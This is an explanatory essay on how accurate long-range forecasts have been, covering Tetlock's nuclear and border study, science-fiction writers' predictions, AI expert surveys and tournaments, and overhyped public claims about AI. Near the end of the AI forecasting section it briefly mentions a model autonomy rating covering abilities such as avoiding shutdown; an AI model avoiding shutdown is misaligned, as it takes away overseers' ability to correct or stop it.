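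Few of the old forecasters said how confident they were. Most of those who did used words such as "likely", which can stand for very different probabilities, and nobody can check a forecaster's calibration without numbers.

The difficulty of the forecasts is also hard to judge. A fair test would compare them with a simple baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time or a straight continuation of the trend, but these rarely exist. Forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known long-range studies had gone back to check the results.

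Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has avoided most of these problems in his research, but much of it covers short periods. In his Good Judgment Project, most forecasts looked one to six months ahead. About a year before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance at favouring the right outcome. Superforecasters did substantially better, and were about as accurate then as eight months later. Muehlhauser thinks this is at least compatible with a slow decline in accuracy over longer periods. Tetlock was more pessimistic in 2015, when he and Dan Gardner wrote that nobody had shown any ability to predict political or economic events ten years ahead, apart from the "excruciatingly obvious" and some lucky hits. But he had collected 25-year forecasts in 1988 and again in 1997, and the second set could not be fully checked until 2022.

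### New nuclear powers and new borders

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, with at least one test explosion as evidence. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that particular borders would change through secession, force or negotiation.

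Tetlock and colleagues chose nuclear status and borders to give the forecasters a chance, since both change slowly and observers can see some of the causes in advance. Predicting who will be president of the United States in 25 years is hopeless, and predicting that Iceland will not build a nuclear bomb is too easy. Forecasters counted as experts if they had spent a good part of their career on the topic or, in 1997, had written about it. The 1988 group had four nuclear experts, and the 1997 group had eleven nuclear experts and nine border experts. The table gives the results, with Brier scores averaged over all three periods.

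| | New nuclear powers | Border changes |
|---|---|---|
| Changes within 25 years | 5 of 42 questions (12%) | 9 of 40 questions (23%) |
| Experts' Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Non-experts' Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |

The nuclear experts did well even at the longest range. Giving every country the base rate, a 12% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power within 25 years, would have scored about 0.105, where lower is better. The experts scored about 0.05 without knowing the base rate. Their warnings were also fairly selective. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts.

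On questions about borders, the experts had no advantage, and the non-experts' tiny lead could easily be chance. Always predicting the base rate of 23% would have scored about 0.17 on the 25-year questions, and the forecasters scored about 0.15. Their errors also grew two and a half times as fast with each extra year as on the nuclear questions.

The most plausible explanation is that nuclear engineers understand what a country needs to build a bomb far better than political scientists understand what causes borders to change. In 1997 one forecaster wrote that many states could build a bomb but were deterred by powerful forces, that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers, and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the following year, and North Korea did so in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few questions might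 reproduce most of the experts' judgement: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it fears for its existence, and whether allies or sanctions could dissuade it. But this explanation was proposed after the results were known, and nobody has measured how well developed either science is.

The nuclear experts' advantage probably didn't come from easy questions, because it held when the researchers looked only at the three countries that acquired nuclear weapons, and when they added Iran and other countries under suspicion. Luck is harder to rule out. The study covers only two topics in one fairly calm period, and expertise helped on just one of those topics.

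Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The samples were small, the measure of expertise was crude, and people had about a minute for each country. The scale rose in steps of 10 percentage points, so anyone who thought a risk was 3% had to round it down to zero. Zeros made up 65% of all answers. The study therefore shows that some people can foresee some slow political changes 25 years ahead, but gives little idea of how common this is. Combining many people's forecasts produced more accurate forecasts than the average individual's on both topics, and helped most at 25 years.

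### How risk accumulates

Long-range forecasts often give the chance that something will happen at least once before a deadline. If the chance is *f* in each period, and one period does not affect the next, the chance over *T* periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

Tetlock and colleagues use the example of a 1% chance of nuclear war each year. The chance of avoiding war is 0.99 for one year and 0.99 × 0.99 for two. Over a century it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.366, so the chance of at least one war is about 63.4%.

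People commonly make two mistakes when they convert a 1% yearly risk of war into a risk for the century. Some add up the yearly risks and get 100%, as though war were certain. By this method the risk over 150 years would be 150%, which is impossible. Adding is nearly right over short periods (ten years at 1% gives 10% instead of 9.6%), so the mistake is easy to miss. Others barely adjust for time, and at the extreme they average the yearly figures and conclude that the risk for the century is also 1%.

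The forecasters of 1988 and 1997 avoided the extreme versions of both mistakes. On average, their estimates were 4 percentage points higher for 10 years than for 5, and another 8 points higher for 25 years. The formula matched their answers better than simple addition did. But most forecasters who gave a five-year risk of 10% or more did not raise it enough for the longer periods. For example, a 20% risk over five years should become 67% over 25 years if the underlying risk stays constant. The nuclear experts came closest to the formula.

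The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Nuclear experts gave an average of 11% for the next 25 years and 40% for the next hundred. The formula turns 11% over 25 years into 37% over a hundred, which is close to the experts' 40%. Non-experts gave averages of 18% and 42%, but 18% over 25 years implies 55% over a hundred. They seem to have raised their estimate too little for the longer period, though the comparison is rough because the formula does not apply exactly to group averages.

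This simple form of the formula works only if the risk stays constant. In that case, someone who gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years would have to give 41% for fifty years. But the risk might rise as the systems improve, or fall once people learn to control them. If it does either, the forecaster has to estimate each year's risk separately and multiply the chances of getting through each year.

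### Forecasts of technology

Researchers have also scored old predictions about technology, and the record there looks worse. One of the best-known lists comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which named 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each one from 1 ("a truly remarkable prediction" that had come true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45% had an average rating of 2 or lower, which he counted as accurate. The panel gave its best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, the widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers, and its worst to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap defences against ballistic missiles.

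Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the 100 forecasts. They may not have meant this as a probability, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, finds a good clue that they did. They followed the list with 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. This implies chances of roughly 17% to 83%, so each of the original 100 should have had a chance above 83%. Kahn and Wiener picked out many real developments but were much too confident. If they gave each forecast a 90% chance and 45 came true, their Brier score was about 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by saying 50% every time.

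Two later studies of long-range forecasts found very different accuracy rates. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) reported 76% for forecasts of military technology 20 to 30 years ahead, while Fye and colleagues (2013) reported 37% for a large collection of technology forecasts. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, takes both figures from the studies' abstracts. The gap may reflect how hard the forecasts were as much as how good the forecasters were. Fye and colleagues compared their results with a model of random guessing, but Muehlhauser did not find the comparison convincing. He then commissioned a follow-up from the same researchers, which treated every forecast as a claim about the year in which something would first happen. This is an odd way to score a forecast such as "average fuel efficiency will be 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000", because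 cars might reach that level early and stay there.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how well thoughtful people predict the future when they are not professional forecasters. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because readers admired them for their stories rather than for the accuracy of their predictions. Arb searched 475 files covering about a third of the writers' non-fiction, and excluded their fiction. If a prediction had no date, Arb usually assigned a deadline based on the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions.

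The table covers predictions at least 30 years ahead and leaves out those that Arb found ambiguous. The last column also excludes predictions about what technology could do.

| Author | All predictions correct | What technology could do | Its effects on the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
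| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents and books on the screens of their phones. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. On predictions Arb rated difficult, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Clarke 14 of 24, but Heinlein only 1 of 17. Karnofsky calls the three "mediocre" overall but not clueless, and argues that even a 50% hit rate on hard questions would justify taking forecasts of transformative AI seriously.

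These figures depend heavily on how people read the predictions. If ambiguous cases counted as wrong, Asimov's 44% would fall to 35%. Arb marked as correct Heinlein's forecast that a giant "electronic brain" would control all aircraft, and one reader objected when Karnofsky posted the results on the forum LessWrong. The person who had collected the data agreed to change the mark to ambiguous, but the reader still thought the forecast was wrong. In a small test described in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model score one of Asimov's articles, and it agreed with Arb on 7 of the 10 predictions they had in common. Another reader suspected that writers whose imagined futures aged badly would never have become famous enough to be chosen.

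The programmer Dan Luu gave much lower scores to the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists who had made enough checkable predictions. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, Ray Kurzweil 7% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. The volunteers who judged Kurzweil's 1999 book gave him 42%. Luu's figure is far lower partly because he used a different set of predictions and partly, it seems, because he marked more strictly. Kurzweil did worse over a longer period. According to Karnofsky, false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one among those Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2019 rather than 2009.

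For comparison, Luu gave the software engineer Steve Yegge 50%, but on only nine predictions, mostly for the next five to ten years, and Luu admits that he picked his successful forecasters from memory. He thinks they did well because they knew their subject in depth and studied their mistakes, whereas the futurists applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to everything. The nuclear experts' results fit this view, but the border experts also knew their subject, and it didn't improve their forecasts. Luu gave his highest score, 100%, to the economist Bryan Caplan, who had won all 23 of his bets. Caplan mostly bet against other people's rash claims, which is a good way to win bets but will never give early warning of a big change.

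Karnofsky and Luu disagree less than their verdicts suggest. Neither found forecasters who reliably predicted major technologies decades ahead, and Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident. The more useful result for AI may be that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein all did better at predicting what technology could do than what it would do to society. Together, they were right in 51% of their predictions about capabilities and 35% of those about social effects, although Clarke made most of the predictions of both kinds. *Futurism's Track Record*, which gives one reader's impressions of many old predictions, similarly suggests that futurists judged technical feasibility fairly well but expected things too soon and were poor at foreseeing long-term social consequences. Scientific American points out that in some of Asimov's misses, the technology was available but people lacked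 the will to use it.

### Events that have never happened

Machine dominance has no base rate, and neither does nuclear war between two nuclear powers. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in combat since 1945, so the 1997 forecasts about such use are probably the closest comparison. Nuclear experts gave it an average chance of 5% within ten years, and non-experts 13%. No such attack happened, and over the 10- and 25-year questions the experts scored 0.01 and the non-experts 0.06, where lower is better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if someone had used a nuclear weapon before 2007, the experts would have scored 0.85 and the non-experts 0.73. A single attack would therefore have made the experts the less accurate group, and nobody knows how close one came to happening.

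Tetlock and colleagues prefer a *logarithmic score* for dangers like this. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If a catastrophe occurs, a forecaster who gave it 10% gets a penalty of 2.3 and one who gave it 1% gets 4.6. Their Brier scores would be much closer together, at 0.81 and 0.98. The logarithmic score gives forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss a small risk of disaster, but it cannot show which forecaster was right if the disaster has not happened.

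Without past cases, forecasters seem to rely on general theories. In the 1997 group, people who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave much higher chances of nuclear war, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.77 depending on the period. Forecasters' estimates of how many countries would get the bomb were almost unrelated to their estimates of war. Knowing a lot about individual countries therefore did little to settle how likely nuclear war was. Forecasts about machines taking control probably also depend on beliefs about intelligence and power, which are hard to test in advance.

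Some of the findings should still apply to AI. Forecasters can use the formula for accumulating risk even when they have to guess the yearly figure, and they can average independent estimates. They also have good reason to distrust anyone who is 90% sure about a technology decades away. But the nuclear experts' success is a poor reason to trust AI experts on who will hold power. Engineers may know what a more capable machine would require, as nuclear experts knew what a bomb required. Whether people would give that machine authority, or could take it back, depends on institutions and politics. That makes it closer to the border questions, on which experts had no advantage.

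The success of "no change" forecasts also does not show that machines will never dominate. In Tetlock's study, someone who gave every country a 0% chance of becoming a nuclear power would have earned a respectable-looking score of 0.12 over 25 years but missed India, Pakistan and North Korea.

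## How accurate have AI forecasts been since 2016, and in which direction did they miss?

Since 2016 researchers have collected AI forecasts that avoid most of the faults of the older ones. The forecasters gave probabilities or ranges, the events were specific enough to check, and many of the deadlines were only a few years away. Many forecasts about *benchmarks*, the standard sets of problems on which developers compare AI systems, underestimated the speed of progress. Many people have concluded from the results that forecasters always do so, but this is much less true for other kinds of question.

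### The 2016 survey and its repeat

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers about 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. The researchers estimated how many years would pass before each had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could reach it within a year if it chose to.

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked the median answers six and a half years later. Because of the extra year in the definition, he counted only what the researchers had forecast for the first five and a half years. He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened and that the researchers had expected about 9. Their Brier score was 0.19, which beats the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. But it is only slightly better than the 0.21 that someone could have scored by knowing that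 10 milestones would happen, but not which ones, and giving each a 31% chance.

Levermore then recalculated the score as if the researchers had placed every milestone sooner or later than they did.

| Change to every date | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.26 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.21 |
| No change | 0.19 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 |

Moving the researchers' dates either earlier or later made their score worse, so there was no general bias that a single correction could have fixed. But errors in opposite directions cancel out in this test. Levermore thought AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. He also shuffled the dates at random among the milestones, which gave a worse score of 0.31. This suggests the researchers had some idea of which milestones would come first,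 although he tried only one shuffle.

The exact scores deserve little weight. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability the researchers had stated, and most milestones had one of their dates exactly five years away. Multiplying those five years by 1.2 gives six, just past his cut-off, so the forecast can drop from 50% to 10%. This may be why a short delay worsened the scores so much. His judgements of what had happened were also partly subjective, and he put the true number of milestones anywhere from 7 to 15.

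The test was even less informative about distant dates. The median researcher expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066. When Levermore scored the forecasts in early 2023, a forecast of 2030 would have scored just as well.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander graded the same survey by its median dates and found that the researchers had expected six milestones too early and six too late. The only result outside their 90% range was that AI had still not beaten the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds*.

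Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same questions and mostly different researchers. This time Alexander counted nine milestones that came sooner than the median forecast and none that came later. None could have come later, because the earliest median date for any milestone was 2024, which had not arrived when he graded the forecasts. Better evidence that the researchers were too cautious is that they had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of being met so soon. Some researchers were also unaware of existing results. They expected AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series in 2027, although a program called Pluribus had already beaten a former champion in 2019. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and met five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

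Alexander suspects that people answer such questions by giving a number of years that sounds reasonable, not by estimating a date. If a hard but possible task always sounds about six years away, that answer could be accurate in 2016 and badly wrong in 2022. In the six years between the surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved about three years later. It would not have moved if people had kept to the same date, and would have moved six years if they had always given the same number of years. If Alexander is right, the 2016 group's good score was partly luck, because AI happened to advance at about the speed that sounded reasonable.

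### Superforecasters against specialists

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists in the risks concerned answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

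By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
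| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025 at the Olympiad, the leading annual contest for school pupils. That result alone would be weak evidence about the superforecasters' calibration, but four unlikely results in a row are stronger evidence. They are not four independent tests, though, because all of them depended heavily on the same rapid improvement in language models.

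Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had already run a forecasting contest on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks in 2021, and progress on both far exceeded the forecasts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a second contest, for 2023, in which forecasts were again too low. Accounts differ on who did worst. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, experts underestimated progress even more than professional forecasters did. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters on the platform Hypermind were furthest off, while the crowd on Metaculus and Steinhardt himself did best. The tournament results fit Sarma and colleagues' account better.

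The tournament's participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 600,000, but the machines captured 10,000. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their lead on the AI questions may reflect general enthusiasm for their own subject as much as special insight.

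Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula.

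### Does a good record make someone right about the long run?

Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, but if people who predict the next three years well also tended to agree about the rest of the century, readers would have an objective reason to prefer their view of where AI is heading. The tournament's organisers hoped to test for such agreement using participants' answers to the short-range questions and their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100.

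Participants who had been right about the near future were about as likely to be alarmed about long-run risks as those who had been wrong. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The more accurate forecasters did not lean towards one view of AI's dangers, which matters more for judging predictions of machine dominance than any of the accuracy scores. It means the experts' worries about AI don't deserve more trust just because, in the table of AI results, they underestimated it less than the less worried superforecasters did. If being right about AI's progress were a sign of sound judgement about its dangers, the more accurate individuals would probably have leaned towards one view. Superforecasters who are sceptical of the danger cannot rely on their general reputation for accuracy either.

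The result does not show that all long-range views are equally good. Thirty-eight questions may be too few to separate skilled forecasters from lucky ones, and many had nothing to do with AI. The two kinds of forecast may also require different knowledge, as the questions about nuclear powers and borders seem to have in Tetlock's study.

A separate survey found much the same over a single year. People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were no more accurate about AI benchmarks in 2025 than people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was well within chance. In its review of the survey, the research organisation Epoch AI points out that someone who expects AI to take decades may still expect fast progress on benchmarks, if they think that progress means little.

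More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

### Forecasts for 2025

The survey that Epoch AI reviewed came from AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. The group was far from sceptical about AI. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

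| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts' reference score is 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (ordinary tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
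| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Participants could also give ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of those ranges did contain it, so people's uncertainty was about right.

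The forecasters may have benefited from good timing. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was under way, and the best reported FrontierMath score rose from 2% to about 25%. According to Epoch AI, the median one-year forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it.

The Cybench error had more to do with how forecasters reasoned. Several who explained their low forecasts said the problems were hard but didn't work out what the existing trend implied. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these might suggest that their models were dangerous.

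### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the forecasts mostly predicted far less progress than the heads of AI companies did. On some benchmarks, AI soon exceeded the experts' modest expectations.

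At the end of 2025, the median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute survey predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a difficult programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

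The experts' forecast was too low, but the test was too small to be a good measure of how much AI had improved. A reader pointed out that the set in question had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while a forecast of 14% amounts to about two, so the experts were off by about three problems. Four earlier models had solved one problem each, and together they had solved three different problems. The problem set also changes over time, and later sets might be harder, although the organisers say the final answer to their question cannot now fall below 33%.

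Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares the panel's forecasts with events up to October 2026. He gives a higher figure for LiveCodeBench Pro, 53% by the end of 2025. Most forecasters expected AI to complete tasks that take a person three hours, with an 80% success rate, by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd, who was on the panel and more optimistic than most, predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 94% in September 2026.

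He blames two mistakes for his low forecasts. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but he set his forecasts halfway between the older, slower trend and the new one. He also assumed that progress would add percentage points at a steady rate, when a rise from 2% to 4% may take about as much improvement as one from 10% to 20%. Both explanations fit the tournament's finding that it is hard to beat a forecast that extends the recent trend.

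Todd's title is too strong, however, because he wrote with more than two months of 2026 left. By then, a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low, but one that was too high usually could not yet be shown wrong. Todd's own prediction that AI developers' revenue would reach $225 billion may be an example. Checking early therefore tends to make forecasters look too cautious, whereas the timing of checks on old forecasts of human-level AI tended to make forecasters look too rash.

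Mathematics may turn out to be the largest miss. At the end of 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and their median date was about 2054. Murphy and colleagues' median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and by October it claimed to have solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd says the prize solution seems to be right but that formal validation could take several years. If it is right, the researchers' median date was almost three decades too late, for an event less than two years away. The 2016 forecast of publishable theorems in 2066, which didn't look wrong when Levermore did his scoring, would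 also be about forty years too late.

In February 2026 Metaculus (2026) extended the trend in its own tests of AI forecasting and projected that AI systems could overtake its general community by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by the middle of 2027. On 5 September an AI system won the site's seasonal tournament for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat the ten best AI systems over the summer by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in the spring of 2025. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system. The projection has held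 up reasonably well and, if anything, put the date for overtaking the professionals a little late.

### Are forecasters too slow about everything else?

The best comparison between types of question comes from an earlier Metaculus tournament with prize money, which Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Its 111 questions covered outcomes from six months to more than six years ahead. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. Each forecast was a probability distribution over possible values, so Prieto could check where in the distribution the true value fell. If the forecasts were unbiased, the true value should fall in the top half of the distribution about as often as in the bottom half, and in each tenth about one time in ten.

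The forecasts showed no sign of bias across all 69 questions together, but they did within some categories. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of new research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as technology companies' share prices, but this could be chance. When a forecast was too high, it was often much too high. The true value fell in the lowest tenth of the forecast range more often than in the next four tenths combined.

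These forecasts look unbiased when combined, even though they underestimated progress on benchmarks. The overestimates also need careful interpretation. Several of the computing questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with training AI. The number of papers in a six-month period can depend on when the large conferences fall. Most of the questions also closed before or just after the release of ChatGPT, and investment in AI has since grown enormously.

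The forecasters were not very accurate in either direction. About 70% of their predictions beat an even spread of probability over the allowed values, but their average score was well below the usual level on Metaculus. Alexander describes a similar gap on yes-or-no questions, where Metaculus forecasts improved on a simple formula by 0.88 points for AI and 1.25 points for all subjects. AI may be harder to predict than most things, or Metaculus may ask harder questions about it.

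Company revenue has surprised people more than the benchmarks have. In the AI Digest survey, the median revenue forecast was about half the true figure, and only 58% of the 80% ranges contained it. The survey had supplied an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, but this explains only part of the error. Epoch AI calculates that someone who started from the correct $6.4 billion and expected revenue to triple would have forecast $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold, to $30.4 billion. One participant scored their own answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence and had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Superforecasters also underestimated the following year's revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that the companies had passed $100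 billion by July.

Revenue is evidence that AI is being deployed, since customers are paying for it. Use at work has also exceeded forecasts, but by less. Most of the Institute's panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. But most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on national output or employment by now, and Todd, who thinks almost everyone underestimated AI, agrees that it hasn't had one.

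Public concern about AI grew less than the AI Digest participants predicted. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem, about three times the true share. Robotics also progressed more slowly than predicted. The researchers of 2016 expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but Alexander judged that none could yet do so when he graded their answers.

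Most forecasts of benchmarks since 2021 and of AI companies' revenue since 2024 have therefore been too slow. Forecasts of computing power before 2023, of public concern in 2025 and of the economy as a whole were not, so moving every AI forecast earlier would have improved some and made others worse.

None of these scored forecasts directly tests who has final control over AI. The AI Digest survey came closest, with a question about how OpenAI would rate its own models for "autonomy", which covers abilities such as avoiding shutdown and improving themselves. The median participant gave a 65% chance that the rating would rise from low to medium during 2025, and it did. But the rating measures capability, so it can rise while OpenAI's staff can still switch the model off.

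## Why do popular predictions overstate what will change soon?

Forecasters in surveys and tournaments have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks. But most people hear predictions about AI from speeches, interviews and headlines. Several of the best-known ones promised too much too soon, and they were about jobs, roads and offices rather than test scores. Nobody has collected a fair sample of such predictions, so it is hard to say how often public figures exaggerate, but anyone can check the wording and dates of a few famous ones.

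### Four famous predictions

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, the neural-network method behind today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The New Republic quotes him as adding, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

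Ten years later, the United States has too few radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists has grown by about 10% and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 there were 7,469 vacancies, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

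Hinton said in 2025 that he had been referring only to image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction was about what software could do, while the advice also assumed that hospitals would need fewer radiologists once software could analyze images. Hinton gave no argument for that assumption.

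Car makers and technology companies made bold promises about self-driving cars in the 2010s. In 2016 Ford said it would have a fully autonomous car in commercial operation by 2021, but Argo AI, the self-driving company it backed, closed in 2022. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla's service in Austin began in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front seat. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has built and sold robots for decades, keeps a list of twenty such predictions by executives. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reports that eighteen of the deadlines have passed and that none of those predictions came true.

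The most quoted figure about automation and jobs comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. They estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, and many headlines reported this as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. Frey and Osborne asked machine-learning researchers to help them judge whether machines could do the work of each of 70 occupations. They then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702 occupations, and counted an occupation as high-risk if its estimated probability of automation was above 70%.

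Frey and Osborne wrote that the high-risk occupations might be automatable over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They did not predict how many jobs would be lost, which would also depend on wages, regulation and public resistance. American employment has grown since 2013, which is evidence against the headlines. It doesn't refute Frey and Osborne, because their estimate was of what machines could do, and their two decades end in 2033.

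In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and nearly all of it within a year. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions, but he did not make clear whose code he meant. By October he was saying that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote 90% of the code for most teams at the company. According to Anthropic's report *When AI builds itself* (2026), AI wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems in May 2026. Google has reported a figure of 75% for its new code. Both companies sell AI and produced these figures themselves.

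Amodei's forecast was wrong by its deadline for programming in general. For his own company, Anthropic, it was close or somewhat late. A forecast of little change there would have been much further off, because Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code before February 2025. But AI's share of code is a poor measure of how much human work it has replaced. If a programmer keeps writing 100 lines a day and an AI adds 900, the AI writes 90% of the code, but the programmer is as busy as before.

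### A demonstration is not reliable performance

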